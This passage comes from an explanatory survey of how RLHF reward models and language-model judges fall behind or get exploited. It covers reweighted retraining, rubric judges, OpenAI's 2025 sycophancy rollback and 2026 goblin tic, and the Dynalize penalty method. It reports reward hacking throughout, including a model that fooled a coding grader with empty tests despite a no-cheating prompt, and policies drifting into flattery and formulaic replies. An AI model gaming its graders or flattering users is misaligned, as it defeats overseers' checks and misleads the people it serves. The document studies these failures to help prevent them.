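where π is the current policy's probability of writing that answer and π₀ is the original policy's. If the chosen answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. With enough data, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on new ones from the current policy. The method retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. It also starts measuring the KL penalty from the current policy, near which the new reward model should be accurate.

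In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the results matched the theory, and three stages brought the policy close to the optimum. Text is harder because the probabilities of whole answers can change by enormous factors, so a few comparisons could dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair of answers then has to become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely for its weight to double. The weights are nearly equal in practice, so it is doubtful how much of the benefit comes from the correction.

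Retraining the reward model helped substantially in summarisation. An 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy rose from 62.9% with a frozen reward model to 73.6% with two retrainings, averaged over three seeds. The win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. On a chatbot task, the best results were only three or four points above those with a frozen reward model.

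Ackermann and colleagues also added parts of the method one at a time, with one run for each version.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| Frozen, with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| Frozen, with the KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with one retraining. Weakening the original penalty alone did worse than the full method. Comparing the weighted reward model with one retrained on equal weights would isolate the effect of the correction.

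More frequent retraining made the results worse. Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave lower gold scores than retraining every 100,000, both at the same KL divergence and at the end of training. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function is responsible, because it starts from scratch after each change of reward model and gives poor estimates until it has caught up. A shorter interval therefore has a drawback even when labels are free.

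Reweighting also cannot supply comparisons that were never made, such as those with won points in the Pong experiment.

### Using the policy's internal states

A policy's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, change whenever its parameters do. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed these hidden states into the reward model so that its scores can depend on the current policy as well as the text. They found that in deeper layers, the hidden states were more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, which suggests that the states carry some information about quality.

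In R2M, an attention module picks out relevant parts of the policy's last-layer states and combines them with the reward model's summary of the answer. The policy's share of the combination starts at zero and grows during training. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It then trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer, so an update takes little enough compute to run at every step. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a term that widens the gaps between scores in a group.

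The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. The length-adjusted win rate was 29.5% with a frozen reward model and 35.6% with R2M. The answers with R2M were about 9% shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%.

The hidden states seem to matter. Updating only the scoring layer, without them, gave 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 67.0% on the summaries, where it was well below the frozen reward model. Adding the hidden states without training the new parts lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 25.6%. In separate runs with a different training algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance was about as harmful.

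The labels for these updates come from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates an answer enough to rank it first in its group, the update reinforces the mistake. Huang, Xia and colleagues nevertheless report that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. The hidden states come from a separately trained network, so they may add information that the original reward model lacked. They are not an external check, however, because that network is the policy being trained. Rewards also rose during R2M runs, but this is weak evidence of better answers because the loss itself encourages larger differences between scores.

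### Written feedback from an expert

A written critique can explain what is wrong with an answer, while a comparison gives only one bit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether critiques could reduce the number of outputs an expert has to judge. The expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, the critic was another copy of the model that produced the work.

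Training directly on the expert's scores was the benchmark for success, and it took on the order of 100,000 judgements. It raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. Training against the unmodified critic, and stopping when the expert's score began to fall, achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for research plans.

One version of the method changes only the critic's instructions. The policy trains for 50 steps, and the expert then judges the quality of 100 outputs. If quality has dropped by at least one standard deviation, training stops and the expert writes critiques of new outputs. A language model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric. The procedure repeats this to get 10 or 20 candidate rubrics, keeps the three that agree best with the expert on other outputs, and averages their scores for the next stage of training.

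For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert judgements, about 50 times fewer than direct training. For research plans, it also recovered about 35%, but this was no better than the unmodified critic. Most of the judgements were used to detect overoptimisation and choose between rubrics. Later rubric revisions added little in either task. Ye and Benton report that overoptimised policies were hard to repair, as Wolf and colleagues found with much smaller models.

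They also tested having the expert focus on particular outputs, such as those where the critic's scores varied most or where the critic and expert disagreed. Neither choice gave better rubrics than random selection. Active selection had been similarly unreliable for the Atari and robot reward predictors.

Fine-tuning the critic on the expert's written judgements worked much better. These runs updated the critic at fixed intervals rather than when quality fell. For stories, the version that used the fewest judgements trained the critic on 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. This recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training. Recovering all of it took 20,000 judgements at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps, which was only about three times fewer than direct training. For research plans, fine-tuning recovered the full gain with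 a tenth of the judgements. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied noticeably, so the exact reductions are uncertain.

The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A critic trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Ye and Benton also trained a critic on the scores alone, with as much data as their largest story run. Each update restored this critic's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but within 200 steps the policy had overoptimised against it again.

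## Faulty reward signals in ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could check the critic against something else, such as a game score, a gold model or a stronger language model. The developer of a commercial chatbot has no such reference for most of what users ask, and trains on several reward signals at once. OpenAI has twice explained publicly how its rewards made ChatGPT behave badly. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and a year later it traced the chatbot's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a single reward.

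### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already updated several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several signals scored the model's responses. To choose and weight these signals, OpenAI considered whether responses were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written principles for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

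The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

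The company did not explain what the primary signal was or how it turned clicks into a reward. Nobody clicks on the responses a model writes during training, so presumably a second model predicted what users would have clicked. That second model would be a reward model trained on users' verdicts on single responses instead of comparisons by paid labellers.

Adding a reward signal can weaken an existing one without changing its scores. Suppose a user describes a bad plan, and the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one. A new signal scores the flattering reply 0.7 points higher. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply still wins, by 0.32 to 0.14. But if a third signal has the same bias and also gets 20%, the primary signal is left with 60%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.28 to 0.24. Testing either addition alone would not reveal the problem.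 OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and not all of the April changes were reward signals, but its early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the combination may have shifted the model toward flattery.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

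The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately disgusting business idea.

### The tests before release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which ran it on prepared sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

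People at OpenAI also talk to each new model before its release. Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model trained to earn users' approval would likely do well on it. GANs whose discriminators contained an ImageNet classifier had a similar advantage on FID.

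The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its findings. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled the team when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. Return visits are a less direct measure of good answers than thumbs-up clicks, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them.

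The fault was in what the labels measured, as it was when evaluators approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The critic was not stale, and regular retraining like Anthropic's would not have fixed it, because newer clicks would have carried the same preference for agreement.

Restoring the earlier version may not have removed all of the flattery. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, one of the first signs of trouble had come in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

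OpenAI observed the model's behaviour and the test results directly, but it inferred the cause. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

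### A reward that favoured goblins

The goblin problem developed over several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time, and acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

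Goblin mentions increased much more with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
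| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Nerdy's prompt explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more fanciful metaphors. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

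OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to search outputs that models produced during reinforcement learning. They compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

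That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself, because outputs that mention a goblin are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

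OpenAI also did not explain why the reward favoured creatures, or whether the score came from a trained reward model or from a language model following written instructions. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected guesses from people who had noticed the habit. One guess was that a few human raters had particularly liked goblin metaphors and that training had exaggerated their influence. The audit located the faulty reward but did not trace the source of its bias, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

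### From the Nerdy personality to other responses

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a metaphor more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. To check for this, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to about 0.1%.

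OpenAI infers from this that the habit spread from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. But something else in the same training run, such as another reward or the data, could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI describes none. Equal growth is also hard to reconcile with the changes between releases, since mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy and by less than two thirds under the default personality. Other stages of training may have suppressed the habit under the default prompt, or the training prompts may have differed from users' prompts.

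### From one model to the next

The habit could also spread through training data. Like many developers, OpenAI reuses its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. According to OpenAI, the Nerdy reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words, and the model began to use them more often. Some of its outputs then became fine-tuning examples, which made the words even more likely.

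A modest preference can compound in this way. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs mention goblins, and the faulty reward makes developers twice as likely to keep those outputs as any others. Goblins then appear in 3.9% of the examples they keep. If the next model imitates these examples faithfully and its developers select outputs in the same way, the share rises to 7.5%, and to 14% after another generation. If the developers then remove the reward and select outputs without regard to goblins, the share stays at 14%. To reduce it, they would also have to filter the data.

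Old outputs help a critic when it learns to reject their flaws, but a policy fine-tuned on those outputs can learn to imitate the flaws. A critic's error can then persist in the policy after developers replace the critic.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The habit could therefore have spread through this data, but OpenAI did not publish the number of examples or measure their effect, so their contribution remains an inference.

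In mid-March 2026, about four months after first measuring the increase, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring the personality removed a prompt but didn't change the model's parameters, so the drop doesn't show that the model's underlying tendency had changed. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

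These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-5.5 acquired it, since OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model was itself trained with the Nerdy reward or picked up the habit only from its data.

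OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the week before it published its explanation on 29 April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Employees had already noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* adds that the instruction appeared twice. It discouraged the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that let users delete the instruction and see the goblins return.

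### What outsiders could check

OpenAI kept the reward models and training data from both incidents private, so outside groups could study only the chatbot's outputs. Arena, a website where people compare language models, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words when not instructed to avoid them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of informal testing in which GPT models did not mention goblins in simple one-turn exchanges, so the habit evidently depended on the kind of request.

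In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether behavior trained under one system prompt transfers to others. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that always included the word "goblin". When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The Llama model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

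Training with a "Playful Mentor" prompt had a much more local effect, with the habit's rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. Zhao and colleagues explain that a habit spreads further when the training prompt brings out behaviour close to the model's default. If they are right, a Nerdy prompt should have kept the goblins mostly to responses given under that prompt, so OpenAI's explanation is incomplete.

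Reused outputs might explain how the creature metaphors spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no added system prompt before training it under more specific prompts, the average gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's fine-tuning data could have had the same effect if it included creature metaphors without the Nerdy prompt attached, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

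These models learned by imitation, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems, with a grader that the model could fool by writing an empty test. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The grader was a program, not a learned critic, but the result supports OpenAI's claim that reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the prompt under which it was rewarded.

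They also tried a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour under the default prompt only. In the coding experiment, it cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, a similar penalty lowered the Qwen model's rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

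## Language models as judges of open-ended answers

A developer who wants a playful chatbot can describe playfulness in a prompt and have a language model score each answer against the description, instead of training a reward model. This requires no new labels. If the scores turn out to favour an unintended feature, such as mentions of goblins, the developer can rewrite the prompt, but such a bias is hard to notice while training is still running.

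### Principles, verdicts and points

Anthropic's Constitutional AI brought written principles into training in 2022 by having a language model criticise answers against them. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduced harmful answers without direct human preference labels. Constitutional AI also introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces paid labellers in choosing between answers, and a reward model trains on the choices. A more direct version omits the reward model and uses the language model to assign a reward to each answer the policy produces.

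A judge can compare answers or award points. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reprints a widely used comparison prompt, in which the judge sees an instruction and the outputs of several models and picks the best one by quality and relevance. Judges are sensitive to the position and presentation of the outputs, according to *Reward Engine* (2026). To account for position, developers can show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of calls. Comparing every pair among eight answers then takes 56 calls instead of 28.

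Scoring answers with points takes only one call to the judge per answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that awards up to five points, the first for relevance and the last for expert knowledge and no padding. The fourth point requires an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A useful answer written like a blog post would get only three points, so the prompt rewards style as well as quality. The scale is also coarse. Many answers in their data scored 4, and a policy learns nothing from two answers with the same score. Yuan and colleagues had the judge score each answer three times and used the average.

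### A rubric score

Rubrics divide quality into separate items. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. For each question they had a rubric whose items carried weights, and a judge returned 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. The score is

S = (sum of weight × verdict over all items) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose that the question is whether coffee raises blood pressure, and that the judge returns these verdicts on one answer.

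| Item | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the short-term effect | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cites a trial lasting several weeks | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covers people who already have high blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies passages from its sources word for word | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The total is 2 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the answer scores 0.33. Rewriting the copied passages would raise the score to 0.67, twice the gain from adding the missing patients. An answer that only copied would score −0.33.

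Shao and colleagues argue that judging concrete items is more consistent than giving an overall score, and less open to the judge's biases. But an item that every answer in a group satisfies adds the same amount to every score, so GRPO cancels it out when it subtracts the group average. As a policy improves, more items in a fixed rubric stop affecting training for this reason.

### What a judge gains over a single number

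Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge can compare several answers, use search results or a rubric, and give reasons that a person can check. Developers can also change its standard quickly, without retraining it.

Lu and colleagues tested part of this advantage by training two reward models on preference data from the same five datasets. One returned a single number for each answer. The other was a language model that read several answers together and wrote out a score for each. On RewardBench, which tests whether a critic picks the better answer, the first averaged 79.68 and the second 83.55. Qwen's standard chat model, without training on these datasets, scored 78.50.

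The difference was larger when the two critics were used to train policies. Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval, the benchmark of general instructions, before this training. Training against the single-number critic lowered its score to 36.40, while training against the critic that wrote out its scores raised it slightly, to 42.24. But the single-number critic did better on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, scoring 72.81 to the other critic's 63.82.

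Judges can also prefer their own outputs, or similar text, to equally good text from another source. In GRPO this is harmless if the judge adds the same bonus to every answer from its own model, because subtracting the group average removes the bonus. But if the bonus is larger for the answers most typical of the model, training strengthens habits the model already has. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends mixing different critic models and adding outside validation where it exists. Later cases back up the first judge with a second judge or a program.

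A developer can also look for a judge's errors before using it. *Reward Engine* describes a method that tests a reward against counterexamples, checks every repair against the cases collected so far, and then freezes the reward during use. In that method, the frozen reward selects among generated candidates. A policy trained against it might still find errors that the counterexamples missed.

### What two fixed reward models encouraged

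Preference reward models still have one advantage over rubrics in that they can pick up qualities nobody has managed to put into words. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) therefore kept a fixed reward model as the main signal in their method, Dynalize, and used a judge only to subtract points.

They tested it on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on readers' preferences. The policy in both tasks was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained for 200 steps with 512 responses per step. They also scored the policy periodically on a separate benchmark for each task to estimate its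 true quality.

With the reward model alone, the proxy score kept rising in both tasks while the benchmark score rose and then fell. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. Replies also grew longer, and they repeated what the patient had just said, lectured on why a technique works, asked several questions at once or ended with a choice of two options. One patient mentioned meeting their wife after a dentist's appointment and having ice cream together. The policy praised the image, asked what she had been like "on that first date", and offered to talk about family or something else instead.

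Each of these habits is sometimes acceptable. A counsellor may well start some replies with "Okay", but not most of them. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has no information about how often the policy uses the same opening in other replies, so a small preference for that opening can lead the policy to use it in most of them.

The stories became even more uniform. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. They treated sheep and ordinary good people as cosmically important, had sceptics give in after a short speech, and ended with several epilogues. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, the notes it writes before the story, even though the reward model never scored them. The share of notes naming r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

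### Penalties written during training

Dynalize looks for such patterns every five steps. A large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, with their reward-model scores and a label showing whether each response beat its group's average. It is instructed to find flaws in the higher-scoring responses that make them worse for the reader. Flaws in the lower-scoring ones need no penalty, because training already discourages them. A flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and the model must describe it clearly enough for a judge to recognise it in a single response. Another check rejects descriptions that overlap with existing ones, and each search adds at most one penalty.

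A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every response against the current list. The reward becomes

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses 62% of the time when the scores differ by half a point. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than half a point still increases the total reward after one half-point penalty. Baldo and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the penalty's size doesn't depend on the spread of scores in a group.

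A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled response triggers it. The search runs in the background, and training uses the old list until the new one is ready.

In counselling, the method found 20 penalties over the 200 steps. The earliest, at step 5, was for telling patients that they had reached an insight before they said so themselves. A penalty for filler such as "Okay, so" appeared at step 47. Until a penalty explicitly covered it, the "Okay" habit grew just as it did without Dynalize, so the method reacts to hacking and cannot prevent it. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, and their penalties stayed on the list to the end.

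The check for overlap was imperfect. Five of the 20 penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, are for unrequested explanations of psychology or of how a technique works. If all five were active, one such explanation could lower a reply's score by 2.5 points.

The benchmark scores were as follows, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for creative writing.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Creative writing, best | Creative writing, step 200 |
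|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Early stopping would not have matched the penalties, because even after 200 steps the policies trained with penalties scored higher than those trained without them had at their best. The policies trained with penalties declined a little from their own peaks, by 0.12 and 1.6 points, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 points without penalties. Their reward-model scores were lower throughout the last part of training, as one would expect if the other policies' higher reward-model scores had come from the penalised habits.

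The policy without penalties showed at least one of the 20 patterns in more than 90% of its counselling replies and averaged more than four per reply. The policy with penalties averaged fewer than two.

Part of the gain arises because the counselling benchmark rates what the penalties target. Its score is the average of five ratings, one of which covers natural, unformulaic language. Averaged over the last part of training, that rating was 1.14 points higher with penalties. The other four, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, were 0.29 points higher on average, but only about 0.10 higher when compared with the best checkpoint from ordinary training. Dynalize seems to have made the counsellor's language much less formulaic while improving its counselling only slightly.

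Language models played the patients and judged both benchmarks, and no psychologist or reader rated the results. The judge, GLM 5.2, had also written the penalties. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and the advantage late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The advantage is therefore not specific to one judge, though all three could rate some responses higher than patients would. The counselling comparison also used only one run of each kind.

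The researchers tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem without penalties, since any repetition by the policy would then appear in the reward model's input. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the scores. Quality still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions.

### Retraining on the discovered patterns

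The penalties and the responses that triggered them seem well suited to repairing the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of replies from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter, and the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

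The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. The quality of a policy trained against the new model again rose and then fell while the reward climbed. Adding penalties during training helped again.

The patterns in this run were mostly new. Most of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, but one of the new ones was for replies as short as "Night." Training on pairs that penalized long-winded replies may have taught the reward model to overrate short ones, although the researchers did not test this. Replies that stacked several questions also came back, even though they were on the original list.

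As with the Pong predictor, tests on existing examples did not reveal the new model's weakness, because the policy had not yet produced the replies that would exploit it.

This is weaker evidence against retraining in general. In Anthropic's weekly rounds, people compared replies from the latest policies and could object to faults that nobody had listed. The new pairs here included no new human judgements. The preferred replies had to score well with the old reward model, so any error outside the 20 patterns could survive or grow stronger. The critic was also retrained only once, then kept frozen for a full run.

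### Rubrics that change with the policy

Dynalize leaves the main reward alone and changes only the deductions. DR Tulu's rubrics supply the main reward, and they change at every step.

Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write an initial rubric, which is kept throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers to the question and what the policy found in its searches, then writes new items. Positive items reward useful facts that some answers contain but the rubric lacks. Negative items penalize tricks for raising the score. For example, the policy could raise its citation precision by copying sources word for word, and an item like the last one in the coffee example would remove the reward for doing so.

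The list would grow without end, so the method drops every added item on which all the answers get the same verdict. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their verdicts and keeps only the top few. This keeps the reward informative, but it can favor trivial items, because any item that half the answers satisfy has the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a stricter test for new criteria. Its prompt calls for criteria describing behaviour that appears in successful runs but rarely in failed ones, and for sharper replacements for criteria that apply to nearly every run. This requires knowing which runs succeeded, which nobody knows for many open-ended tasks.

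Shao and colleagues compared several types of fixed rubric over 500 training steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. With one general rubric for all questions, the average after training was 54.8. It reached 55.6 with rubrics that a language model wrote for each question without searching the web, and 56.7 with rubrics based on web searches. In a longer comparison, training without the evolving rubric items gave scores up to 2 points lower than training with them, and the gap widened as training went on.

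The full training run raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving items probably account for a modest part of the improvement. Even so, one would expect a widening gap if a fixed rubric slowly becomes outdated. The benchmarks also grade answers with rubrics, which people wrote or checked, so a policy trained on rubrics may benefit somewhat from the shared format.

The judge did not need to be stronger than the policy. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 59.6 when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric items and its smaller version judged the answers, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was trained from, did both. Shao and colleagues attribute the rubrics' quality to the extra information available to the model that writes them, which sees the search results and several competing answers. The policy writes each answer without seeing the others.

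Other methods train the rubric writer as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy and the rubric writer together, and Rubric ARM, which alternates between training a rubric writer and training the judge that applies the rubrics.

### A judge calibrated on checkable tasks

A language model that rewrites its own judging criteria may drift without anyone noticing. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to prevent this in Kimi K2, its 2025 open model, by tying the judge to tasks with known answers. The Kimi team calls this a self-judging mechanism because the model acts as its own critic.

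For open-ended prompts, K2 writes several answers, and its critic ranks them by comparing pairs. The critic applies core values, rules designed to stop reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of request. It first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.

The policy also trains on mathematics, coding and other tasks where a program can check the result. The critic continually trains on the policy's current answers to these tasks and their verified results. This is the usual way to keep a critic from becoming outdated, and here it needs no human labels. Moonshot expects the critic's improved judgement to carry over to writing and conversation.

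That transfer is the weak point, because verified mathematics can teach a critic to recognize a bad argument but not a dull story or a condescending reply. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on creative-writing prompts and 54.5% on hard prompts. The next-best model in Moonshot's comparison won 72.8% on the creative-writing prompts. These figures are for the finished model, so they don't show how much the calibrated critic contributed.

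### Policy and judge in one model

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments, without any checkable tasks. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and used 3,200 human-written examples to teach it to follow instructions. To teach it to judge answers, they used 1,630 model-written evaluations, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored them using the five-point scoring prompt. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the next used 6,942. Because the same model writes and scores the answers, training it to write better answers also changes how it judges them, and Yuan and colleagues report that its judgements improved too.

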